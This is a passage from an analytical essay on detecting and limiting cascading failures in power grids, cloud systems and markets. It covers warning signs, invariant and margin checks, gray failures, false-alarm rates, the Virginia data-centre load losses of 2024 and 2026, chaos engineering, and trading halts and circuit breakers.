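*Quantifying local stability and noise levels from time series* (Heßler and Kamps, 2025) reanalyzed the August 1996 data with a method that estimates the speed of recovery and the noise separately. The noise rose sharply about two minutes before the line trip that investigators regard as the trigger. Heßler and Kamps suggest that current may have begun leaking from a line into a tree, or that demand had changed suddenly. The speed of recovery mostly changed in abrupt steps that matched known equipment failures, such as the loss of generators at one power station.

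They also report that some earlier studies misread the time scale of one of the 1996 recordings, which made warning signs appear to change smoothly before a cascade. Correcting the error weakens the case for relying on slow recovery alone. The jump in noise might still have been useful, but one blackout is not enough to tell how often such jumps occur on days when no blackout follows.

### Contradictions and shrinking reserves

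An invariant is a relation that holds in any working system, so a violation means that something is wrong, whatever the cause. For example, the water entering a tank, minus the water leaving it, must equal the change in the amount inside. If the meters show 40 tonnes an hour going in and 10 coming out while the level reading stays constant, then a meter or the level sensor is wrong, or the tank is leaking. A check of this kind compares the three readings and raises an alarm if the discrepancy, here 30 tonnes an hour, exceeds what measurement error could explain.

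Independent sensors that measure the same thing should agree. If two disagree, at least one is faulty, but the comparison doesn't show which. With three, the system can usually rely on the two that agree. This comparison fails when the same problem affects every sensor, such as ice (a common-mode failure), because the sensors can agree on a wrong reading.

In software, an invariant can be a simple rule about the result, such as "the main record must contain at least one address." Checking that rule would have detected the AWS fault of October 2025 at once, even if nobody had foreseen that two copies of a program could interfere with each other. If the program had checked the rule before each change, it could have refused to delete the last address. A control room can also send itself a test alarm every minute and have a separate device sound if the test doesn't arrive. That would have revealed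 the frozen alarm software in Ohio within minutes.

Software can also learn relations between measurements from data, but this worked poorly on the sodium plant. The better of Blakely's two learned detectors flagged every altered reading when a disturbance made sensors noisier, but no more than 2% of altered readings under any other disturbance. Physical laws make better invariants than learned patterns when engineers have the sensors to check them. Grids often lack some of those sensors, for example on small generators, whose output British operators have to estimate.

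A margin check measures how much more a system could withstand. A grid company compares its reserve with the largest loss a single fault could cause, and a robotaxi company can compare incoming requests with the number its agents can handle. The margin shrinks before anything fails, and operators can measure it without predicting what will use up the rest.

Engineers have to choose the right margin to monitor. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* estimates that the Iberian grid's inertia at the time of the blackout was between 2.19 and 2.69 seconds, meaning that the spinning machines stored enough energy to supply their full output for that long. Inertia helps predict how fast frequency will fall after a loss of generation, but it doesn't measure how much reactive power the grid can still absorb. *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (2026) proposes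 expressing a margin as the time left before generators lose synchronism, which operators could compare with their response time. The paper notes that Spain crossed a voltage limit instead, which would need a separate margin.

Albustami and Taha compare existing checks. Real-time contingency analysis calculates flows and voltages on the transmission grid after each possible loss. Voltage stability studies calculate how much more demand the grid could carry before voltage collapses. Neither calculates how far a loss would raise the voltage at the relays of nearby power plants, and the failure in Spain spread through such voltage rises.

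### Measuring from the user's side

A component can pass every health check and still be useless to the people who depend on it. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), a paper based on Microsoft's Azure cloud, defines a gray failure as one that at least one user or dependent program detects but the system's own monitor does not. It reports that gray failures are behind most cloud incidents. The overloaded service in the retry example was a gray failure because its servers worked at full speed while every customer waited in vain.

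Health checks usually take a different path from user traffic. In one Azure case, a faulty driver cut virtual servers off from the network. The servers sent their regular "alive" signals through the physical machine they ran on, so the monitor kept receiving them, and nobody acted until a customer complained. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes servers that answer every test message even when a processor core is faulty or the memory is overloaded.

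In another case, a storage server was nearly full, but a bug hid this from the software that assigned new data. The server kept crashing, restarting and receiving more data until the monitor detected the repeated crashes and removed it. This reduced the total storage space, so more servers filled up and the failure cascaded. The monitor had correctly detected each crash but not the lack of space that caused the crashes.

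Spare equipment can make gray failures worse. If a network has n central switches and a request sends messages to m servers, each over a switch chosen at random, the chance that the request uses one particular switch is

1 − (1 − 1/n)^m

If a network has 20 switches and a request involves 100 servers, the request has a 99.4% chance of crossing any given switch. One switch that silently loses some messages can therefore delay nearly every request, and each added switch could develop the same fault. But if a switch stops completely, the network detects the failure and routes messages around it.

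To catch gray failures, a company can run a program that uses the service as a customer would. Every minute, from several places outside the data centre, it might sign in, store a file, fetch it and compare the two copies. The program records the share of attempts that succeeded and the time they took, and a fall in the share indicates a problem whatever the cause. Huang and colleagues warn that too many such tests can burden a system that is already struggling. *Live Forensics for Distributed Storage Systems* (2019) points out that the tests also cannot find a fault that has not yet reached users. Internal checks are better for faults of this kind, such as a disk that is slowly filling up.

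A failed test does not locate the fault. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) cites a study of 101 reports of hardware that had slowed down instead of stopping, in which diagnosis could take hundreds of hours. Huang and colleagues recommend comparing observations from many machines. If 1,000 servers report occasional delays and most of the delayed messages passed through one switch, operators have good reason to suspect that switch, which they could not have identified from a single server's data.

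Users can also report unfamiliar failures, but only if they can reach the company, which San Francisco's city staff struggled to do during the blackout.

### 2,600 false alarms for each real event

All these methods have to distinguish a rare failure from a very large number of normal moments. A detector that checks once a minute runs 1,440 checks a day. If 0.1% of those checks raise a false alarm, it produces 1.44 false alarms a day. If the failure happens once every five years, operators will see about 2,600 false alarms for each real failure, even if the detector catches every real one.

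An operator who receives an alarm from this detector has good reason to think it is false, even though the detector is 99.9% accurate. To produce only one false alarm per real event, the detector could be wrong only once in 2.6 million checks. Few researchers have enough data to measure an error rate that small.

A control room also runs more than one detector. At this rate, a hundred detectors would produce 144 false alarms a day even if no real fault occurred. Guidance recommends that number as the total for all of an operator's alarms. These false alarms would also add to any alarm flood.

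For this reason, Blakely chose a false-alarm rate before comparing detectors. At one check every 30 seconds, a rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day and a rate of 1% about 29. Many other studies report accuracy or an F1 score, but an operator cannot work out the number of interruptions from either. Hu and Cheng's best detector correctly classified about 99.3% of five-second windows. Even if only one normal window in 1,000 caused a false alarm, a single sensor would produce 17 a day without the further step of looking for a run of abnormal results.

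### Acting on weak evidence

Alerting only when two detectors agree removes most false alarms if the detectors err independently. If each checks once a minute and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of checks, one detector alone would produce about 2,600 false alarms in five years, while the pair would produce about three. However, the pair misses more real events. If each detector catches 90% of them, the pair catches 81%.

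Independence is hard to achieve, because a storm or a change in operating conditions can set off both detectors. If the second detector also went off for one in ten of the first's false alarms, there would be about 260 joint false alarms in five years. Detectors that measure different things, such as a margin check and a test from the user's side, are less likely to be wrong together than two trained on the same data. *Identifying System-Wide Early Warning Signs of Instability in Stochastic Power Systems* (2016) proposes another way to combine signals. It uses a model of the grid to weight each PMU's measurements in a single measure of stability, and tests this on a model with 2,383 connection points.

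Operators can also match their response to the strength of the evidence. After one unusual score, they might record more data and ask a colleague to look. If a second signal is also abnormal, they might postpone maintenance or start a reserve generator. They would disconnect customers only if a direct measurement showed that no margin remained.

An alarm that is usually false can still justify a cheap response. If a blackout would cost €1 billion (an assumed figure) and one alarm in 2,600 is real, a measure that always prevented the blackout would be worth taking after every alarm if it cost less than about €380,000. If it worked only half the time, the limit would be €190,000. Running an extra generator for an hour might well cost less than this, but disconnecting a city would cost more. With 1.44 alarms a day, though, even a cheap measure becomes a permanent expense, like Red Eléctrica's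 extra use of gas since the blackout.

The response should also be easy to reverse and harmless if the operator has misunderstood the alarm. Reconnecting lines in Spain and removing servers that failed AWS's health checks were easy to do, but each created a new problem. When the cause is unknown, it is safer to add whatever reserve is running low, or to stop taking on new work, than to make a correction that works only if one particular explanation is right.

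### Detection when the time budget is seconds

Detection takes time. Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues' method uses two minutes of data, and Hu and Cheng's needs five seconds for one sensor and up to a minute to combine several. For slow faults such as clogging in a distillation column, which develop over 10 to 60 minutes, Hartung and colleagues consider a trade-off between reliable and early alarms unavoidable.

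In Spain, a detector that needed five seconds of data would have taken more than a quarter of the 19 seconds between the first two major trips. In Britain in 2019, the wind farm failed before any of these detectors would have collected enough data.

Early detection can help operators even when they do not know which component will fail next, if it reveals a loss of margin while the system is working normally. In Ohio, a contingency check with up-to-date data would have given operators an hour's warning. In Spain, a measure of the remaining voltage control might have let operators act during the ten calm minutes before the final voltage rise.

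If only seconds remain, the detector has to trigger equipment directly, so a false alarm causes an unnecessary action. Fast voltage control can tolerate this because it adjusts constantly and can correct itself a moment later. Load shedding cannot, because customers would lose power more than 500 times a year if the detector with 1.44 false alarms a day controlled it.

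## Finding failure modes before they cause an outage

Operators with only seconds to respond can do little about a failure they have never heard of. They need to have learned about it months earlier, from deliberate tests or a near miss. Virginia had a near miss in July 2024, when data centres drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid almost at once. NERC published the main cause within six months, but in July 2026 about 3,800 MW of load disconnected from the same grid in much the same way.

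### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230 kV line and caused a short circuit. Most faults on overhead lines last only a moment, so after relays disconnect a line, equipment automatically reconnects it. This fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another short circuit. The equipment tried three times at each end of the line, with the first attempt at both ends together, so the area had six short circuits in total.

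NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that in each of the six dips, the nearby voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for at most 66 milliseconds. Together the dips lasted about a third of a second. Relays cleared every fault correctly, and the data centres disconnected themselves, without any grid equipment doing it.

Data centres have uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), which take over when the voltage drops. A battery UPS normally returns the computers to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. A rotary UPS runs the computers from a flywheel while a diesel engine starts, and someone usually has to switch them back to the grid by hand. Some data centres also have controls that count voltage dips and move the load to backup power, typically after three dips within a minute. The load then stays on backup power until someone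 reconnects it to the grid.

At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the combination of repeated reconnection and dip counting. Each makes sense alone. Reconnection quickly restores a line after a passing fault, while three dips in a minute suggest that more may follow, and batteries can carry the load only briefly. But many data centres counted dips in the same way, so they disconnected together. Engineers who studied only the line, or only one data centre, would have had little reason to expect this common-mode failure.

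The lost demand pushed the grid's frequency to 60.047 Hz (normally 60 Hz) and its voltage to 7% above normal. Operators disconnected capacitors to lower the voltage, and NERC found no significant operating problem.

### Two years of warnings

NERC's review, published in January 2025, recommended that grid companies obtain models of how large customers respond to faults, study how much demand a fault could remove, and consider these customers when setting automatic reconnection. It left open whether data centres should have to register with NERC. Less than six weeks later, another 1,500 MW of demand left the grid in the same area (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*). PJM runs the high-voltage grid in much of the eastern United States, and Dominion is the electricity company in that part of Virginia. By March 2025, NERC was using the nickname "3 strikes you're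 out" for the counting scheme in its slides (Bauer, 2025).

NERC then asked grid companies how well prepared they were. The companies' models could not predict how 25,504 MW of the 33,282 MW of data-centre demand would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest, for the third time in its history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026).

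The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), listed seven actions. They included collecting data centres' protection settings, identifying faults that could remove dangerous amounts of demand, installing fault recorders and setting up direct communication with data centres. Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but the alert did not require them to take the actions and carried no penalties.

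On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's mandatory standards, ordered NERC to file the first such standards for data centres by the end of the year. The next large loss occurred on 22 July.

### The loss of July 2026

*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's and Dominion's preliminary findings. At 07:56:09 a conductor on a 230 kV line pulled out of its fitting, which had apparently overheated because of improperly tightened bolts. Equipment reconnected the line at once and tried again 16 and 21 seconds after the fault. Three seconds after the last attempt, the log records a loss of 2,970 MW.

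The lost demand raised the voltage, and at 07:57:40 another 1,099 MW of demand switched to backup power in response. NERC had reported no such second wave in 2024. The second wave is the more worrying part of the event because each customer that switches to backup power raises the voltage for those still on the grid. In Spain, high voltage had disconnected one generator after another in a similar loop.

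PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two losses and more than a fifth of the demand in Dominion's area. Frequency reached 60.092 Hz, and PJM's operators brought the balance between supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes. Automatic protection and operators disconnected capacitors and connected two reactors within four minutes of the fault. Both waves were over by then, and the grid withstood them mainly because it had enough margin.

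The line had gone through four short circuits in 21 seconds, enough to trigger a scheme that acts after three voltage dips. However, the preliminary findings attribute the loss only to how the data centres' equipment responded to abnormal voltage, and do not name dip counting as the cause. The same mechanism was probably involved, but this has not been established.

### Why a known near miss recurred at 2.5 times the size

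Near-miss reporting usually aims to warn everyone who might face the same danger. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach clearance near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The accident led to a confidential reporting system, run by NASA since 1976, that collects near misses from every airline.

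In Virginia the warning was passed on, but the grid companies that received it could not change the data centres' settings. NERC had addressed its alert to them because data centres were not subject to its standards. The data centre operators could change the settings but had little reason to, because their backup systems had worked, their computers had kept running, and the risk was to the grid.

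The grid companies did control the timing of reconnection. In both events, the later attempts came about 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the fault. Eighteen months after NERC's recommendation, this line was still following almost exactly the schedule that had set off the counters in 2024. Spacing the attempts so that no more than two dips fell within any minute might have kept most of the data centres connected. A line with a temporary fault would sometimes have stayed out of service longer, but that would probably have done less harm than losing 3,800 MW of demand.

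The lack of harm in 2024 and 2025 also made it easier to plan for future customers first. David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, says such requirements need to be in place before a customer connects. He is right, but that doesn't address customers who have already connected. The industry had faced a similar problem when wind and solar plants disconnected during minor disturbances, and PJM and its members responded with voluntary guidelines in 2019.

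Data-centre developers also have a reasonable concern. Their trade group told SAN that guidance should reflect what the equipment can do and should not single out one industry. A rule would not keep equipment connected if the equipment could not meet it. That is a reason to find out each site's limits, which grid companies mostly had not done.

### The proposed ride-through rules

A ride-through rule sets how long equipment must stay connected while voltage or frequency is abnormal. The limits below come from PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), which applies to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more.

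| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | No limit |
| 80% to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

Under the draft, a site would have two seconds after a dip to return to at least 90% of its earlier demand. The draft also bans schemes that disconnect a site only because of the number of dips. A limit on single dips would not have addressed these schemes in 2024, when the longest dip lasted barely a quarter of the time allowed for its depth. Where equipment needs such a scheme, the site must withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds.

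*PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) reports that Dominion requires customers to ride through at least six reconnection attempts, while AEP, another utility in PJM's region, requires only two consecutive disturbances. A site that met only AEP's minimum could have disconnected at the third voltage dip in the 2024 incident.

Existing sites are the hardest to address. Under the draft, they would have until November 2027 or later to comply, although PJM could order a site that endangers the grid to do so within 90 days. Texas exempts many sites that were running or had signed agreements before mid-November 2025. PJM sent its proposal to FERC on 16 November 2026 (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026). NERC filed its own proposal that month (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026), but its minimum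 ride-through requirements are not due until 2027. A similar fault next summer could therefore affect much of the same equipment, with the same settings.

### Causing small failures on purpose

An organisation can also look for failure modes without waiting for a near miss. In chaos engineering, engineers deliberately disable part of a live system. They choose a measure of normal service, such as the number of videos customers start each second, and predict that it will hold steady. Then they cause a fault that affects a small share of customers, compare those customers with the rest, and stop if the service gets worse.

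Netflix made the practice of deliberately causing failures well known with a program that shuts down its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. The company later rehearsed the loss of an entire AWS region by moving all its customers there to other regions. When DynamoDB failed in northern Virginia in September 2015, Netflix moved its customers with only a brief disruption, and it credited the rehearsals for this.

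Facebook had never rehearsed the network failure that caused its 2021 outage. Companies are reluctant to break the part that everything else depends on, so live tests tend to leave out the worst failures.

NERC's alert recommends a form of fault injection for new data centres. Engineers would raise and lower the voltage, by at least 10% where possible, with the computers installed and running. The test could reveal a protection setting that is too sensitive to high voltage. It would probably not have revealed dip counting, which needs several deep dips in quick succession to trigger it.

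### Too many combinations to simulate

Engineers can disconnect parts of a simulated grid without affecting customers, but they cannot try every combination. A grid with n components has n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 sets of three, so a grid with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. If each simulation takes a tenth of a second, one computer needs 14 hours for the pairs, 192 days for the sets of three and about 131 years for the sets of four. Using more computers shortens these times, but each extra simultaneous outage multiplies the number of simulations by hundreds.

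Testing combinations at random is mostly wasted effort. When Hines and colleagues searched the Polish grid, only one pair in about 1,300 caused any further outage. Margaret Eppstein and Paul Hines proposed a faster method in 2012. A program disconnects a random set of lines large enough to cause a blackout, then tries random smaller subsets until it finds one that still causes one, and repeats the process with that subset. Halving a set of 80 four times leaves five lines, which the program then removes one at a time to find which are needed to cause the blackout. This method finds many dangerous combinations but cannot prove that it has found them all.

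Studies missed the danger in Virginia because their models did not represent how data centres respond to repeated voltage dips. Both large losses began with a fault on one line, which every N-1 study already includes, so simulating multiple outages would not have revealed the danger. Because 77% of data-centre demand was unpredictable, simulating more combinations would mostly have produced more incorrect results.

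### Predicting overloads that outlast their cause

Metastable failures, which are self-sustaining overloads, are difficult to find by testing because they depend on the combination of load, queue length, timeouts and retries. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) uses fast, rough tools to find where to apply slow, accurate ones.

The example is a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives five. Programs that use it wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. A mathematical model tracks the number of requests in the queue and the number waiting to be retried, and calculates which way each is likely to move next. The resulting map has a tipping region at about 40 queued requests and 30 waiting retries. The queue tends to empty below that region and to grow and stay long above it.

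Isaacs and colleagues call such a model metastable, roughly, if it has at least two separate groups of states and the system settles into one quickly but takes far longer to move to another. An overloaded server may in theory recover by chance, but customers would wait much too long.

They then simulated a surge of 15 requests a second for ten minutes and found that a larger queue kept the server from recovering. The server recovered with a queue limit of 35 requests, but with a limit of 150 it had not recovered half an hour after the surge. A request at the back of a full queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, but the program that sent it stops waiting after five. With a limit of 35, the longest wait is about 3.5 seconds, so the server answers every request it accepts in time.

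The model runs in seconds, the simulator in minutes, and a stripped-down copy of the service on real machines in several hours. Engineers can run the model thousands of times to narrow the search to a few dozen simulations, then test one predicted failure on the real service. However, after the surge, retries made up a 20% higher share of requests on the real machines than in the simulator, and Isaacs and colleagues had not yet found out why. They had simulated at most three connected services at a time.

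AWS was already using the method to advise its teams and aimed to rule out metastable failures in all its services. Five months after the paper appeared, the system that manages EC2's servers had a metastable failure that lasted for hours. The programme failed to prevent it, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model was wrong, since engineers may never have applied it to that system.

### Failures in which nothing breaks

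System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT, looks for accidents that can happen while every component works as designed. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information comes back. For each control action they ask whether it could cause harm if the controller

- does not take it
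- takes it in the wrong circumstances
- takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

They then work out why a controller might do any of these.

In the Virginia case, the action is "switch the site to backup power". It is harmful if many sites take it together while the grid is recovering, or if they stay on backup long after the voltage has returned. This can happen because the controls count local dips and receive no information about the wider grid or the neighbouring sites. The problem is easy to see with hindsight, but a data-centre company that drew only its own site in the diagram would probably have worried about switching too late instead.

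Leveson reports that analysts applied STPA to a US missile defence system shortly before testing and deployment, and found so many ways it could launch an interceptor by mistake that the work stopped for six months. In many of these cases, every component behaved as intended. The method depends on analysts drawing the system boundary widely enough, and it does not estimate how likely each danger is.

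### Drills without a script

Operators who know which fault is coming mostly practise carrying out a procedure. An unscripted drill also tests whether they can detect and diagnose the fault. In an international study at a nuclear simulator in Halden, Norway, 14 licensed crews faced a burst tube in a steam generator. With the usual radiation signals, all but one crew identified and isolated the damaged generator within the time allowed. When another fault hid those signals, half the crews exceeded the time limit.

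The crews had practised for burst tubes, so the second result showed that they depended on one familiar cue, which ordinary training would have hidden. A grid company could run a similar test by recreating Ohio's frozen alarm software in a simulator without telling the operators, then timing how long they take to notice. However, a drill that didn't model data centres realistically would not have prepared anyone for what happened in Virginia.

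### What testers fail to imagine

A common objection is that testing reveals only the failures testers can imagine. PJM's draft rule, for example, would require sites to stay connected through at least six voltage dips, the number that occurred in the 2024 incident. A site that just met this requirement could still disconnect at the seventh dip.

But engineers can test margins and recovery without knowing what will trigger a failure. At AWS, they could have disconnected a test copy of the server management system from its database for three hours, then reconnected it and watched whether it recovered. The test could have exposed both the self-sustaining overload and the lack of a recovery procedure, even if nobody had foreseen the race condition that emptied the address record. The copy would have had to be large enough, though, because a small backlog might have cleared by itself.

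The size of the simulated failure matters on a grid as well. After 2024, a planner who simulated another 1,500 MW loss of demand would have found that the grid could withstand it, but learned little about a loss of 3,800 MW. Planners would learn more by increasing the simulated loss until voltage or frequency leaves its safe range, then comparing that loss with the amount of demand that could disconnect at once. The data centres in Loudoun County alone can draw about 4,250 MW.

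Someone still has to choose which quantity to vary in a test, and whether to raise or lower it. NERC acknowledges that engineers had traditionally planned for large losses of generation but not for large losses of demand. Similarly, automatic load shedding in Spain protected the grid against too little generation while the voltage was too high. Testing in both directions roughly doubles the number of tests, but this is little work compared with searching every combination of outages.

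## Automatic limits and emergency stops

Once planners know how large a loss a system can withstand, they can set an automatic limit, a rule that slows or stops an automated process when a measured quantity passes a threshold. Much of the evidence on how these limits behave comes from stock markets, because exchanges record every trade and halt trading fairly often.

The table compares automatic limits with manual stops. The trading threshold is the American one that Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. The load-shedding threshold is the British one from 2019, and the rate limit is an assumed figure.

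| Method | What is measured | Trigger | Speed | Who restarts the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | Fall in a share index since the previous close | 7% | At once, for 15 minutes | The exchanges, at a fixed time |
| Load shedding | Grid frequency | 48.8 Hz | Under a second | Operators, when there is enough generation |
| Splitting a grid into islands | Whether two regions are still in step | Loss of synchronism | Under a second to a few seconds | Operators on both sides |
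| Rate limit on automated changes | Number of changes in a period | 5% of servers in ten minutes | At once | Software when the period ends, or an engineer |
| Staged rollout | Health of the machines already updated | Too many crash or stop reporting | Depends on the wait between stages | Engineers, with a corrected update |
| Manual stop | Whatever an operator can see | The operator's judgement | Seconds to hours | A person with authority to restart |

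Splitting a grid into separate sections, called islands, can stop a failure from spreading. When the lines between Spain and France tripped in April 2025, the Iberian grid collapsed but the rest of Europe kept its power. After a split, each island has to match its own supply and demand. If an island uses 1,000 MW and generates only 900, it must disconnect 100 MW of demand or find other power almost immediately. Operators must match the islands' frequency, voltage and phase before reconnecting them.

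A good limit acts before the failure has spread and relies on a reliable measurement. It responds to a failure's effects, whatever the cause, and leaves the system in a state that is safe even if all systems enter it at once. Limits that fail usually lack at least one of these properties.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), describes a nervous market with few buyers and one very large seller. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute,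 regardless of price.

This rule treated heavy trading as a sign that there were many buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings. If trading of this kind raises the volume from 30,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 5,400 a minute instead of 2,700, even though no new investors want to buy.

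By 2:45:28 pm, buy orders for the E-Mini had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the price had dropped 1.7% in 15 seconds. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The seller's behaviour makes it more likely that the pause caused the recovery, though the timing alone does not prove it. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 or so in the six minutes after it, while the price was rising. Since the selling continued, the recovery must have come from returning buyers, and the pause had given them a moment to reconsider.

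A five-second pause gives computers time to reset and traders time to look again at a price, but an advisory committee was concerned that it is too short for anyone to digest important news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The exchange now also pauses overnight trading in US share index futures for two minutes after a move of more than 3.5% within an hour, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*.

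### Knight Capital's missing limit

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had no automatic limit to stop its order software from trading endlessly. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened on 1 August 2012, when the New York Stock Exchange began a new trading programme.

Knight had written new code for the programme, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. That server still held code for a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched this feature on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped the old feature once an order was complete. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, the setting switched on the old feature, which kept buying and selling because nothing stopped it when an order was complete.

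Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute it stayed connected.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails that pointed to the old feature. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building but could not quickly tell where it came from. Technicians searched for the cause while the software kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to run the old code as well.

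Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades, but exceeding it did not block new orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Blocking orders at that amount might often have stopped trading needlessly, because the account also held other positions. But even a $100 million limit would have blocked new orders within a minute if it had been enforced automatically.

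A limit on positions can stop mistaken orders without anyone knowing about the old code or missing updates behind them. Knight tended to guard only against causes it had already seen. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million after mistakenly trading on data from a disaster drill. It responded by changing the system involved and adding an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised it for not checking more broadly whether it could stop mistaken orders from any source.

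### Stale prices and 1,278 halts

A limit that responds to effects still has to measure them correctly. Load shedding could not stop the Iberian collapse partly because it responded to frequency, while the underlying problem was voltage. On 24 August 2015, the index used to trigger the US market-wide trading halt included old prices.

On the morning of August 24, 2015, the NYSE opened many shares late, and the S&P 500 index kept using the previous Friday's closing prices for them. By 9:35 am, five minutes into trading, the NYSE had opened only 38% of its companies in the index. If half of an index by value has not opened and the other half has fallen by 10%, the index shows a fall of only 5%. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) found that the published index never fell more than 5.2%, while a large fund that tracks it fell 7.8%. The market-wide halt requires a 7%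 fall in the index, so it was never triggered.

The lack of a halt may have done no harm. The fund reached its low by 9:35 and had risen above its opening price by 9:40, so a 15-minute halt could have interrupted the recovery.

Halts in individual securities interrupted trading. Moise and Flaherty (2017) explain in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that software averages a security's prices over the previous five minutes and allows trading only within a set percentage of that average. If quotes stay at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, the exchange halts the security for five minutes. It then collects orders and reopens trading with an auction.

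There were 1,278 such halts on 24 August, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange. Those products averaged more than three halts each, or at least 16 minutes without trading.

These halts weakened the process that normally keeps a fund's price in line with the shares it holds. When a fund becomes too cheap, traders buy it and sell those shares. This is risky when they cannot trade the fund or the shares, or do not know what either is worth. About 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows, according to Nadig (2015) in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*. One exchange, NYSE Arca, also limited how far a price could move when trading resumed. SEC staff found that this slowed the rebound, according to Financial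 Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

The halts and late openings do not fully explain these price gaps. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also fell far below the value of the shares it held, although all of those shares had opened on time.

### When everyone stops together

The five-second pause in 2010 applied to everyone trading the E-Mini. At about the same time, many companies that normally stood ready to buy and sell individual shares stopped trading because their own systems paused automatically. Their staff then had to assess whether the prices were real, how much they had already lost, and whether exchanges would cancel some of the trades. Some companies offered to trade less, and a significant number withdrew completely.

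Each pause protected the company that used it, but customers' orders to sell kept arriving when there was hardly anyone left to buy. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from earlier ones. The CFTC and SEC staff concluded that one company's withdrawal may have little effect on a market, but that many withdrawing together can cause a crisis. Robotaxis that stopped in traffic and AWS health checks that removed healthy capacity relied on a similar assumption that the rest of the system would keep working.

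On crypto exchanges, the automatic limit is often a forced sale. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of a cryptocurrency through a perpetual future, a contract with no end date. A 10% fall would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange sells the position before the loss gets that large. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that exchanges rely on these forced sales to stay solvent. But if many traders hold similar positions, each sale lowers the price and can trigger others.

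When liquidations leave a shortfall, an exchange can use auto-deleveraging, which closes winning traders' positions according to a fixed rule. On 10 October 2025, liquidations on the exchange Hyperliquid reached $2.1 billion in 12 minutes and left a shortfall of $304.5 million, according to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026). Hyperliquid took $704.6 million from winning traders, more than twice the shortfall. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that this rule closed about $2.05 billion of positions, concentrated within five minutes.

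*Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) argues that exchanges of this kind often cannot wait for someone to decide how to recover losses, so they have to apply a rule immediately. Using a rule is reasonable when they have five minutes, but a rule that keeps the exchange solvent can still harm its customers. A trader may hold a winning position to offset a losing one elsewhere, and if the exchange closes the winning position, the trader is left with only the losing one.

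The forced sales probably did not drive the fall alone. The October cascade followed abrupt news about tariffs, and *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the branching as subcritical, meaning that each forced sale triggered, on average, fewer than one further forced sale. On this account, the sales amplified the shock but would have died out without further outside pressure.

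### Do halts calm markets?

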